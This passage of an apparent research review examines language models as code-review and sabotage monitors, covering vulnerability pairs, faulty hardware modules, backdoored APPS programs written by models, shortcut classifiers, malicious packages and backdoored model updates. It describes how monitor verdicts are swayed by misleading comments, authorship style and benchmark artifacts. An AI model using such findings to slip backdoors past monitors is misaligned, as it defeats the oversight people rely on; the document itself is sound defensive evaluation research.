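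No language model got more than 6% of the pairs correct. The models missed most of the vulnerabilities, which is the opposite of how gpt-5.2 failed. Without worked examples in the prompt, they flagged at least one affected function for only 5% to 34% of the vulnerabilities.

The drop from earlier scores doesn't show that models had memorized the older pairs. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 1.1% here and 21% on the pooled pairs, but Lu and Lagaisse had switched off its reasoning mode, while Cichoń and Dmitruk let it reason at length. Lu and Lagaisse also required answers to contain only a label, so models couldn't write out their reasoning even with the "chain-of-thought" prompt, which listed points to consider.

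They also tested older detectors trained specifically for this task. One, LineVul, had an F1 of 0.91 when they trained and tested it on BigVul, a widely used collection of vulnerabilities. The same trained detector got only 2.3% of the new pairs correct. Another version of LineVul, trained on a different dataset, flagged a vulnerable function for each of the 200 vulnerabilities but got no pairs correct, because it also flagged the patched functions.

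Scores on PrimeVul's pairs have changed little since GPT-4's 12.9% in 2024. The seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested through online services scored between 7% and 18%, with Opus 4.8 at 9% and gpt-5.2 at 8%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may score higher. Pair-correct scores could also stay flat even if newer models were better at telling vulnerable functions from patched ones, if those models also flagged code as vulnerable more readily.

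## Correct programs and slightly faulty ones

Another common kind of minimal pair is a correct program and a version of it with a single fault. Researchers label each program by running it on the tests for its task, and it counts as correct if it passes. Test results are firmer evidence than repair histories, which supply most labels for vulnerability pairs. The model also gets a written description of what the program should do, and the program is usually short and self-contained. So wrong labels and missing context should explain less of a low score here than they do for vulnerability pairs.

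The usual way to make a faulty version is mutation, where a tool makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing a comparison operator. Not every mutation creates a fault. If a loop counts up from 0 in steps of 1 and stops when `i == 10`, changing the condition to `i >= 10` has no effect. A test set that labeled this "equivalent mutant" as faulty would count a monitor's correct answer as wrong. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a set of 1,217 pairs whose makers had a language model insert one error into each working solution, then discarded the versions that still passed the tests. Running the tests is safer than asking a model whether the change matters. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) reports one recurring error in which models treat each statement in isolation, so they miss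 that earlier code rules out the only values for which a mutation would make a difference.

### Twelve models reviewing hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested models on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of its 114 pairs has a correct module and a faulty one, and the modules are 6 to 134 lines long. In 97 pairs the faulty module is a language model's failed attempt, and in the other 17 engineers inserted the fault by hand. Mahmud simulated every module and kept a pair only if the correct version passed its test and the faulty one failed. Twelve models then judged one module at a time against its specification.

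Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. Their false-alarm rates varied far more, from 2% to 59%. The table shows six of the models, with d′ and c calculated from the published error counts:

| Model | Faulty modules missed | Correct modules flagged | Pair-correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% | 3.9 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% | 4.0 | −0.4 |
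| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 57.9% | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 0.9 | −0.2 |

These scores are much higher than those on vulnerability pairs, where the best of Cichoń and Dmitruk's 68 models got 27% of pairs correct.

GPT-4.1 flagged 67 correct modules and missed only 2 faulty ones. If the two distributions are equally wide, a monitor with its criterion midway between the means makes both kinds of error equally often, so GPT-4.1's criterion must be far too low for a balanced test. With a d′ of 1.9 and a criterion at the midpoint, it would have been right about 83% of the time instead of 70%.

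Moving GPT-4.1's criterion would close only a little under half of the gap between it and Claude Haiku 5.5, which was right 97% of the time. The rest of the gap is a difference in discrimination. The exact split is uncertain because GPT-4.1's d′ depends heavily on those 2 misses. With 6 misses, its d′ would have been 1.4.

Changing the prompt gives cleaner evidence that the criterion can shift without a change in sensitivity. Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict before the reason. A second format told the model to trace the circuit's logic and give its reason before the verdict. With the second format, GPT-4.1 mini's false-alarm rate fell from 54% to 18%, but its miss rate rose from 3% to 14%. Its d′ hardly changed (1.9 to 2.0), while c went from −1.0 to −0.1. But Gemma 4 31B's false-alarm rate fell from 39% to 16% with no increase in misses, which raised its d′ from 2.1 to 2.8.

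Putting the reason before the verdict seems to matter more than instructing the model to trace the logic. In a follow-up with three models, changing only the order raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while adding only the instruction lowered it by about 1 point. In 15 answers in the standard format, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Gemma, for example, called a module correct, then wrote that it computed XOR where the specification required XNOR.

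Repeated sampling didn't help, because the errors came from how a model read a particular module and not from randomness in its answers. Mahmud asked each of three models for five verdicts on each module, and all five agreed for 93% to 94% of modules.

#### Were the models reacting to the fault?

A model that flags 59% of correct modules will also flag many faulty ones for no good reason. Mahmud therefore had other models check the explanations behind all 1,309 flags on faulty modules. About 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. Even for GPT-4.1, only eight or nine of its 112 flags on faulty modules relied on false technical claims. It usually found the real fault in a faulty module, though it also often invented faults in correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B did worse, flagging 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explaining only 41% of them. A person checked the explanations that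 the judging models had called false, but not the ones they had accepted, so the 94% may be somewhat too high.

In most pairs, the two modules also have different authors, since a language model wrote the faulty one and the correct one is the task's reference solution. A reviewer might therefore react to style instead of the fault. Mahmud's second set of 50 pairs suggests that style is unlikely to be the main reason models flag faulty modules. Each faulty module in that set is a reference solution with one operator or value changed, and the twelve models together flagged 98% of them.

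Simulation labels also needed checking. Six modules in the original set of 120 pairs had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator or the reference design. Those six made up half of the apparent misses, and Mahmud removed them from the main results.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In March, Jin and Chen (2026) had found a similar tendency to reject correct Python programs in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They took pairs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three public collections of programming tasks. Five models answered three versions of the prompt. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

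Asking the models for more than a verdict usually made them reject more correct code. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 73% when it also had to explain its verdict and provide a fix. Its miss rate fell from 2.4% to zero. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the false-alarm rate rose from 26% to 34% and the miss rate fell from 8.5% to 5.5%, so d′ stayed at 2.0 and c fell from −0.4 to −0.6. But Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs on all three collections when it had to explain its verdict, and more only when it also had to provide a fix.

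Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting a supposedly correct program. Of these, 48% were based on an alleged flaw in the program's logic, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% were based on an invented requirement, 13% on an alleged error at a boundary, and 12% on a misreading of the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

#### The November replication

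In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study with newer models and found serious problems in the original data. The MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. The 533 MBPP pairs contained only 91 distinct correct programs, so a single wrong label could count against a model several times. More than half of the distinct faulty MBPP programs didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which reviewers were prompted to ignore.

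Farrag checked every program against the strongest public tests available and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. This left 424 correct programs and 612 faulty ones. Six models reviewed all of them under the three original prompts. These are the shares of correct programs that each model rejected:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
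| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| All six | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

Across the six models, the hit rate was already 99.0% when the prompt asked only for a verdict, so it had almost no room to improve. It was 99.2% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. With the longer prompt, d′ calculated from the combined rates fell from 3.6 to 3.4, and c moved from −0.5 to −0.7. The longer prompt therefore made the models slightly more likely to flag code, but no better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

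Farrag's replication supports the direction of Jin and Chen's result but not its size. All six models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix. With the original programs and scoring, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 14.9% to 20.3%, while in the original study it rose from an average of 41.9% to 60.7%. The proportional increases were similar, at a factor of 1.37 in the replication and 1.45 in the original. Farrag changed the models, settings and system prompt together, so we can't tell which change lowered the rates.

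Even the audited labels marked some faulty programs as correct. Farrag ran counterexamples on programs that the models had rejected, along with some others, and eventually found defects in 79 of the 424 "correct" ones. With corrected labels, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for a verdict with an explanation and fix. These rates may be slightly low, because the search concentrated on rejected programs and could have missed defects in accepted ones. The corrections also raise doubts about Jin and Chen's list of bad reasons, since some of the alleged logic errors may have been real.

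Asking for explanations reduced false alarms for several of Mahmud's models but increased them for Farrag's. The placement of the explanation probably accounts for some of this difference. In Jin and Chen's prompts, which Farrag reused, the verdict comes first, so the explanation is written too late to inform it. The prompts also mention a fix before the model has decided whether anything is wrong, which may suggest that something is. No experiment has tested the effect of placement by moving the explanation ahead of the verdict in those prompts.

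Stronger models were less affected. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs under the explain-and-fix prompt, compared with 18.6% for Haiku 5.5. Permission to run code was of limited use. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, caught all 157 faulty HumanEval programs but rejected 18% of the 143 that had passed the audit. It issued commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Those runs could show that the fix worked but not that the original program was faulty.

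### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

If a monitor reacts to the fault itself, its verdict should change when someone adds a fault and stay the same when someone rewrites the program harmlessly. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They started with 332 correct programs, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both judged correct. For each program, they made a mutant, which is a copy with a small fault added, and a
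 rewritten version that behaves the same. The harmless rewrites included turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping two independent statements, and renaming a variable.

Both models flagged at least 88% of the mutants, and GPT-4-turbo flagged 97% of the Python ones. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half in both languages. A test with only mutants would have missed these false alarms and made GPT-3.5-turbo look excellent at detecting faults.

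The rewrites may not have caused all of those rejections. Crupi and colleagues used only programs that both models had accepted, and some of those acceptances were probably due to chance. GPT-4-turbo had accepted just 46% of all the correct Python programs in the study. They compared the new verdicts with these earlier ones, so the results don't show how often a model would have rejected an unaltered program on a second attempt.

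The same study reports that models underrate human-written code. That finding is weak because every human-written program in the test was correct. The study measured bias as the average verdict minus the average true label, which for correct programs can show underrating or no bias, but never overrating.

Later results suggest that newer models are steadier. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 faulty refactorings, which are automatic rewrites that should have preserved a program's behavior but didn't. In one, the original program read the first item of a list only if a condition was true, but the rewritten version read it every time and crashed when the list was empty. GPT-5.4 judged 93.8% of the cases correctly, and verdicts mostly stayed the same when the researchers altered the programs without changing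 their meaning.

The 93.8% is a hit rate. Every refactoring in the set was faulty, so the set can't give a false-alarm rate. Of the 226 faults, 185 stopped the program from compiling. Only the other 41 changed its behavior, and these are closer to what a sabotage monitor would need to catch.

### Comments and names that sway a judge

A harmless rewrite can also show which surface features a model responds to. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 tasks in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per task. They added comments, renamed variables or inserted unused functions, none of which changed what the programs did. These changes affected all six models they tested.

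Moon and colleagues report accuracy on correct and incorrect programs separately, which is enough to calculate d′ and c. Here are GPT-4o's results for Python:

| Change to the program | Incorrect programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 15.3% | 1.4 | +0.3 |
| Comment saying the code is correct | 51.0% | 7.8% | 1.4 | +0.7 |
| Random variable names | 55.4% | 12.7% | 1.3 | +0.5 |
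| Comment implying a beginner wrote it | 71.0% | 20.4% | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| Comments describing a different task | 82.5% | 39.5% | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The changes mostly shifted the criterion and had little effect on d′. If comments like these were more common in one half of a test set, they would create a difference in flag rates unrelated to the faults. Removing comments before review, as Debsarkar and Nahata did, prevents that.

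Some of these reactions may be reasonable. A comment that describes the wrong task is a defect even though the program runs correctly, and a human reviewer might well object to it. The comment that declares the code correct is a better test of bias. It affected Llama 3.1 70B more than GPT-4o, cutting Llama's hit rate on Python from 84% to 58%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem persisted in a 2026 test by Zhao and colleagues. Adding irrelevant notes about formatting and trivia to the prompt, without changing the code, cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77% to 63%. Neither study included the strongest current models.

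### From accidental faults to deliberate ones

High hit rates on mutants probably overstate how well a model would detect sabotage. Mahmud tested twelve models on mutants and on real mistakes made by language models, using the same 42 hardware designs. The models missed 1.8% of the mutants and 5.6% of the real mistakes. Mahmud suggests this is because a mutation changes one visible symbol, while a model's mistake is embedded in code written to look right. Similarly, Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the Java programs that had failed their tests but no more than 12% of the mutants, although the two sets came from different starting programs. Sabotage would also be embedded in code written to look right, so real mistakes are a better proxy for it than mutants.

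Real mistakes still differ from backdoors because most faulty programs in these studies fail ordinary tests, whereas a backdoored program passes them. The faulty programs most like backdoors are among the "correct" ones that Farrag later found to be defective. They had passed the strongest tests available but gave wrong answers on unusual inputs. In one group of 39, 22 failed only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer Java can store. In 29 of the 39 cases, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect. So models can sometimes find a fault that appears only on rare inputs, even when the tests miss it. We can't calculate a hit rate from these cases, though, because Farrag found them by examining programs that models had already rejected.

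The task also differed, because these reviewers had to decide whether a program met its requirement. A perfect reviewer would therefore flag every ordinary bug. If 5% of programs contained an accidental bug and one in 1,000 contained sabotage, only about 2% of that reviewer's flags would be for sabotage.

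## Backdoored and honest programs

The standard public test of backdoor detection uses APPS, a collection of programming problems. For each problem, it pairs an honest solution written by a competitive programmer with a backdoored one written by a language model. Eight models released by early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote most of the backdoors.

The backdoored programs are closer to sabotage than accidental vulnerabilities or mutants are, because a model made each one faulty on purpose and the fault survives testing. But they form poor minimal pairs with the honest programs, because the two authors' naming and layout differ throughout.

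Each of the 1,209 training problems has one backdoored program and one honest program, but each of the 1,375 problems in the usual test set has only one program. Of these test programs, 172 are backdoored and 1,203 are honest. Because they aren't paired, a pair-correct score can't be calculated from them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all 172 backdoored test programs. Researchers remove the comments before testing because comments in the backdoored programs often name the backdoor.

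### Twenty-four open models as monitors

In August 2026, Jha ran 24 open models on this test set, with between 0.36 billion and 32 billion parameters. The prompt asked each model whether the program had a backdoor, YES or NO. Jha ignored the answer itself and recorded how strongly the model favored one word over the other:

suspicion score = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next word, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two words. The difference gives a graded measure of evidence even for a model that would answer NO to everything. It also avoids the formatting errors that weak models often make when asked for a number, and the many ties that whole-number scores produce.

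Jha's main measure was the average hit rate at false-alarm rates below 10%. Random guessing scores 0.05. The 24 models scored from 0.028 to 0.803, and 18 did better than chance. The best two were Qwen3.6-27B at 0.803 and Gemma-4-26B at 0.781. The largest model, OLMo-2-32B, scored only 0.166, so size did not reliably predict performance. Prompt wording also made a large difference for a weak monitor, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored from 0.069 to 0.228 across six prompts.

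Jha checked whether program length was an obvious shortcut and found that it had an AUROC of 0.47, about the same as guessing. Jha also built a second test from 767 backdoors written by six models. Monitors that did well on the first test also did well on the second (a rank correlation of 0.95). Jha takes this as a sign that they weren't detecting one attacker's style.

That conclusion is reasonable, but a monitor that was suspicious of any code written by a language model would also have scored consistently across the six attackers. All six sets of backdoors shared the same pool of 600 honest programs, which people had written.

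### A classifier that counts words

Debsarkar and Nahata tested how well a classifier could perform on the same data without analyzing what the programs do. Their bag-of-words classifier records how often each word and each pair of adjacent words occurs in a program. It learns a weight for each word and pair from labeled examples, and adds up the weights to score the program.

They trained the classifier on the 1,209 training problems and ran it once on the test set. Its AUROC was 0.806, with a 95% interval from 0.771 to 0.841. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times, 95% of the AUROCs were below 0.541. The median AUROC for Jha's 24 monitors was 0.610. Only four of them beat the classifier, and all four have at least 24 billion parameters.

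The comparison favors the classifier, which learned from about 2,400 labeled programs made in the same way as the test programs. The monitors had no such training. The result means that a detector can get an AUROC of 0.8 on this test set without finding any sabotage, not that counting words is a better way to find it.

The words the classifier weighted most heavily suggest how it told the programs apart. Those that pointed to honest programs reflect habits of human contest programmers, such as using very short loop variables, while those that pointed to backdoored programs include `if` and `and`, which occur in any added special case. Words like `if` and `and` are ambiguous evidence because a backdoor may itself be a special case, so the classifier could have been picking up a crude sign of sabotage.

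If so, the sign had little to do with whether the sabotage worked. Debsarkar and Nahata also ran the classifier on matched pairs of programs that solve the same problem. It ranked 94% of the pairs correctly when the backdoor worked and 88% when the backdoor never triggered. It also worked across attackers, ranking 97% of pairs correctly when they trained it on backdoors from some sources and tested it on those from another. A shortcut based on style would therefore also produce the consistent performance across attackers that Jha found in the monitors.

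Removing comments reduced the classifier's advantage but did not eliminate it. With comments left in, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.891, higher than that of 22 of the 24 monitors.

### Clues in the problem

Debsarkar and Nahata gave a second classifier only the difficulty of each problem, the number of test cases and the length of the problem statement, without any code. Its AUROC was 0.766 (0.731 to 0.800), and it also beat 20 of the 24 monitors.

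The cause is how the test set's makers chose its honest programs. Of the test problems, 892 had a backdoored solution, but in 720 of them the backdoor failed. The makers put the human solution to each of those 720 problems in the honest class. The label "honest" therefore partly indicates that the problem was hard to backdoor. A small number of tests is more likely to miss a fault, so problems in the backdoored class have 21 test cases on average, compared with 39 in the honest class.

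This shortcut probably threatens monitors less than the difference in authors does, because Debsarkar and Nahata's monitors received the problem statement but not the number of tests. The pattern also depends on which problems the classifier learns from. When the researchers trained it on problems outside the test set, its AUROC was 0.298, well below chance, because many of the honest programs in that training data came from problems with only two or three tests. Leaving those problems out raised the AUROC to 0.629, still higher than the scores of 14 of the monitors.

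Matched pairs prevent a classifier from using facts about the problem as a shortcut. Both programs in a pair are written for the same problem, with the same statement, difficulty and tests, so a classifier that uses only those facts scores exactly 0.5. This is a good reason to use pairs even when the two programs differ in much more than the backdoor.

### Changing who wrote what

Pairing doesn't remove the difference in authors. To measure the effect of that difference, Debsarkar and Nahata had Claude Sonnet 5 write both programs for each problem, with a separate request for each. Within 13 tries per problem, it wrote both an honest solution and a working backdoor for 99 problems. Each of those problems then had four programs: an honest one by a person, an honest one by Sonnet 5, a backdoored one by an older model and a backdoored one by Sonnet 5. The researchers matched each honest source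 with each backdoored source and refitted the word classifier for each of the four combinations.

They also ran Sonnet 5 as a monitor, with no training on the task. The table shows the AUROC of both detectors (one problem is missing from the monitor's results):

| Honest program by | Backdoored program by | Word classifier | Sonnet 5 monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Older models | 0.789 | 0.944 |
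| A person | Sonnet 5 | 0.953 | 0.755 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older models | 0.905 | 0.966 |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0.749 | 0.819 |

The classifier and the monitor respond to different features of the code. Replacing the older models' backdoors with Sonnet 5's made the classifier much better at separating backdoored programs from human code, but it made the monitor much worse. Nothing suggests that Sonnet 5's backdoors are more obvious, so the classifier most likely improved because of a stronger contrast between a person's style and Sonnet 5's.

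Who wrote the honest program made little difference to the monitor's AUROC. Against the older backdoors, it was 0.944 with a person's honest code and 0.966 with Sonnet 5's. A difference that small could come from randomness in the monitor's scores. When the researchers had it score the same programs twice, it gave exactly the same score only 41% to 72% of the time, depending on the kind of program.

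#### What was left with a single author

If style were the classifier's only clue, its AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5 when Sonnet 5 wrote both programs. It fell only to 0.749. Debsarkar and Nahata express this as the fraction of the classifier's advantage over chance that remains:

ρ = (AUROC with one author − 0.5) / (AUROC on the original pairs − 0.5)

For the 99 problems, this ratio is 0.249/0.289, or 0.86, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.09. So most of the advantage remained, and possibly all of it, since the interval includes 1.

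The figures are lower on larger sets that keep one attempted backdoor per problem, whether or not it works. Hardly any work (14 of 623 for Sonnet 5 and 2 of 611 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model). The classifier kept 69% of the advantage on Sonnet 5's programs but only 10% on Haiku 4.5's, with an AUROC of 0.534. For Haiku's programs, then, nearly everything the classifier could use came from the difference between authors.

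Part of the advantage that remained for Sonnet 5 came from how the requests were worded. Sonnet 5 used a `main` function in 67% of its backdoored programs but only 38.5% of its honest ones, while Haiku never used one. When the researchers requested the honest program in the same words as the backdoored one, leaving out only the request for a flaw, the share of the advantage that remained fell from 69% to 39% in the large set and from 86% to 66% in the set of working backdoors. A dataset written entirely by one model can therefore still contain a shortcut, because the model may write differently in response to different prompts.

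It is unclear what the rest of the advantage consists of, but it doesn't depend on the backdoors working. The classifier's AUROC on the 99 problems was 0.751 with working backdoors and 0.745 when the researchers substituted failed attempts. The choice of problems may matter more. On the 64 problems that appear in both sets, the share that remained was 82% with the sampled attempts and 75% with working backdoors, a difference well within the margin of error.

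The study's closest thing to minimal pairs is a set of near-copies, which Sonnet 5 made by adding a backdoor to its own honest solutions. On 427 of them, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.625 and retained 37% of its original advantage. The AI monitors read only programs that Sonnet 5 had written separately, so there is no comparable figure for them on the near-copies.

#### A monitor's scores when the backdoor fails

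The best evidence that the Sonnet 5 monitor was reacting to actual faults comes from Sonnet 5's attempted backdoors, almost none of which worked. Across 617 problems from the large set, the monitor's average suspicion score was 6.6 out of 100 for these attempts and 4.0 for Sonnet 5's honest programs, compared with 79 for the older models' backdoors. Its AUROC on Sonnet 5's pairs was 0.564, while the word classifier's was 0.750 on nearly the same pairs.

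The lower score is better for a sabotage monitor here, because very few of those programs did anything wrong on their triggers. A monitor that reads code for its behavior should mostly fail to separate them from honest ones, but the classifier did separate them. The two detectors' decisions on individual programs were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04).

### Backdoors that did no harm

Some of the backdoors that the dataset counts as working are harmless too. Suppose the rules of a programming problem limit valid inputs to those where M is no larger than N, and a program's output differs from an honest solution's only when M is larger. No valid input can make that program fail, and any output is acceptable on an invalid one. The program would still count as backdoored, because the original definition requires only that the two outputs differ on the trigger. Debsarkar and Nahata call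 such a trigger illegal.

To check the labels, the researchers had Claude models write a validator for each problem, a small program that tests whether an input obeys the problem statement. The models saw the statement but none of the triggers, and every validator accepted all of its problem's stored test inputs. The researchers then compared each backdoored program's output on its trigger with the majority answer from up to ten human solutions. If a program failed either check, they tried up to 40 similar legal inputs to see whether it went wrong on any of them. A longer search might have confirmed a few more backdoors, so the number rejected is an upper limit.

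In the standard test set, 24 of the 172 backdoored programs failed. Seventeen had only an illegal trigger, and seven gave a wrong answer on a public test. The dataset's checks had missed those errors because they allowed numerical answers to be slightly off, so they accepted 47610330 where the right answer was 47610390. Another seven programs could not be classified as passing or failing.

Removing the 24 hardly changed the comparison between detectors. The word classifier's AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.817, the published monitors gained a median of 0.010, and the classifier still beat 20 of them.

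The rejected programs also help show what Jha's four best monitors were reacting to. Against honest code, those monitors had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.96 for the remaining backdoors and 0.70 to 0.81 for the rejected programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both groups, so a difference in authorship can't explain that gap. It could explain why the monitors still told the rejected programs from honest code better than chance. But some of the rejected programs have visible flaws that matter only on illegal inputs, and a monitor could reasonably rate them as suspicious.

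#### Comparing two attackers

Wrong labels did much more damage to a comparison between attackers. The table shows how many backdoors the Sonnet 5 monitor caught when it flagged 2% of the human solutions to the 99 problems:

| Problems | Older models' backdoors caught | Sonnet 5's backdoors caught | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99, before the checks | 77% | 37% | 40 (28 to 52) |
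| The 54 where both backdoors are real | 78% | 61% | 17 (0.02 to 32) |

The checks rejected 40 of Sonnet 5's 99 backdoors but only 14 of the older models' backdoors. The prompt for Sonnet 5 had not asked for a legal trigger, and 34 of the 40 had only an illegal one. The other six gave the correct answer on their triggers. Before the checks, Sonnet 5 had looked like a far more dangerous saboteur than the older models.

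The monitor had mostly treated these programs as harmless. Its median score was 5 for Sonnet 5's rejected backdoors and 68 for Sonnet 5's other backdoors. The first comparison therefore counted dozens of sensible verdicts as misses. Some of the change between the two rows also comes from dropping 45 problems, which may not have been typical.

Both catch rates in each row use the same threshold and the same honest programs, so a looser criterion for one attacker can't explain the difference. But it's uncertain whether there is a real difference. The 17-point difference is about nine programs out of 54, and its interval barely excludes zero. The threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate depends on the two most suspicious of 99 human solutions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the difference shrinks to 8 points and the interval includes zero. Setting the threshold with Sonnet 5's honest programs instead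 of people's gives catch rates of 83% and 74%.

The monitor was also judging programs written by the same model and may have been biased in their favor. Haiku 4.5, which wrote none of these programs, did about equally well on both sets, with AUROCs of 0.850 for the older models' verified backdoors and 0.822 for Sonnet 5's.

#### Honest programs with hidden faults

A label based on behavior can also mark honest code as backdoored. *Improved Monitoring of Backdoor Insertion During Code Refactoring* (Lohrbeer, 2025) describes a small project with about 60 samples in which a model rewrote existing code without being told to sabotage it. The project counted a rewrite as backdoored if a test could show that it behaved differently from the original program, and 41% of the honest rewrites met that definition.

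### Do monitors use these shortcuts?

Debsarkar and Nahata don't claim that published monitors do this. Their evidence mostly suggests that the Sonnet 5 monitor doesn't, since it far outscored the word classifier on the original pairs and its results hardly changed when the honest programs had a different author.

Nobody has repeated the author swap with the 20 monitors that scored below the classifier, so their scores could reflect weak detection of backdoors, a weak preference for human code, or both. The risk that a score reflects code style is greater for a monitor trained on these pairs, because training would reward it for learning the style of each class. Debsarkar and Nahata tested only two monitors, both untrained.

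A monitor that had learned to recognize human code would fail badly when watching an AI coding agent, because the AI writes both the honest and the sabotaged programs. It might flag nearly all of them or none, depending on its threshold, and its AUROC on the benchmark would not reveal this problem.

Debsarkar and Nahata recommend three checks for any monitor benchmark:

- Report the scores of simple baselines beside every monitor's score. The baselines should include word counts, facts about the problem and program length, each with its score on shuffled labels.
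- Pair each class with code by another author and see how the scores change.
- Before comparing attackers, confirm that every trigger is a legal input on which the backdoored program is wrong.

If these checks reveal a shortcut, the researchers advise having one model write both the backdoored and the honest programs from one prompt, and choosing the honest programs regardless of whether an attack on the same problem succeeded.

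Their own results suggest that swapping authors is the most informative check for a monitor. A baseline's score shows only that a shortcut exists, while the swap tests whether a particular monitor responds to it. The advice to use one author is sensible but not sufficient, since the word classifier still had an AUROC of 0.693 on working backdoors after the researchers had matched the author and the prompt. Length can also be a clue. In four of five sets of recorded agent tasks, the number of characters alone separated honest runs from harmful ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.802, even though the same three models had produced both kinds of run.

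### Malicious packages

Attackers also publish harmful code openly, in packages that programmers download and install. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless real packages from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They chose short harmless packages because malicious ones tend to be short. The malicious and harmless packages differ in purpose and author as well as in whether they do harm, because they aren't matched pairs.

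The models rarely missed a malicious package but often flagged harmless ones. Each model was tested with five kinds of prompt and, in most cases, three temperatures. The models caught fewer than half of the malicious packages in only 1.6% of these set-ups, but precision, the share of flags that were correct, was below 50% in 51% of them. A model that caught all ten malicious packages with a precision below 50% must have flagged at least 11 of the 93 harmless ones, or about 12%. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages per malicious one. At that ratio, only about one in ten of such a model's flags would be correct.

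The prompt had a large effect. The average F1 was 0.74 with a plain request but only 0.23 with a few worked examples added, not much above the 0.18 that a model would get by flagging all 103 packages. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with an average F1 of 0.99 across all its set-ups. Only ten of the packages were malicious, though, which is too few to tell the better models apart reliably.

A second test hints at the cause of the false alarms. The researchers took 370 malicious packages in which experts had labeled the harmful lines, and asked the models which of 47 kinds of malicious behavior each package contained. The models often reported behavior that wasn't there, and about two-thirds of their reports of malicious network activity were wrong. Ordinary operations such as requesting a web page, running a setup file or writing to a file led to many of the false reports. For example, a model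 might describe a script that downloads a safe program as one that installs malware.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that the models match keywords instead of following what the code does. That would also explain why the models flagged so many harmless packages, since harmless software often uses the same operations as malicious software. But all the packages in this second test were malicious, so the test doesn't directly show why the models flagged harmless ones. The expert labels also have gaps, and in at least one package the model's description was more accurate than the label.

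### Reviewing a change to a model

A monitor can also review an update to a model instead of a program. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, studied updates to a small language model that writes code. The backdoor was in the model itself. When a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, the model wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A script compared the model's weights (its learned numerical settings) before and after the update and produced a one-page list of the words the update affected most. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read this page along with a brief stating what the update was supposed to change.

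The model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%), which gives a d′ of about 3.1 and a *c* of about +0.5. The 95% interval for the hit rate is 73% to 96%, and the false-alarm rate is very likely below 4.1%. The model also described the change correctly in all 40 backdoored updates it flagged.

Bulut then changed the evidence but not the updates, which tests the reviewer's reasons much as a minimal pair does. When Bulut removed the lines that revealed the backdoor from the page, the model flagged none of the 47 updates. When the same number of other lines were removed instead, it flagged 41. When the brief said that the new address was intended, it flagged only one. The weights and the page were the same as before, so only the stated purpose could have changed those verdicts. A description of the assignment could help a code monitor in the same way, since a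 file alone doesn't reveal intent.

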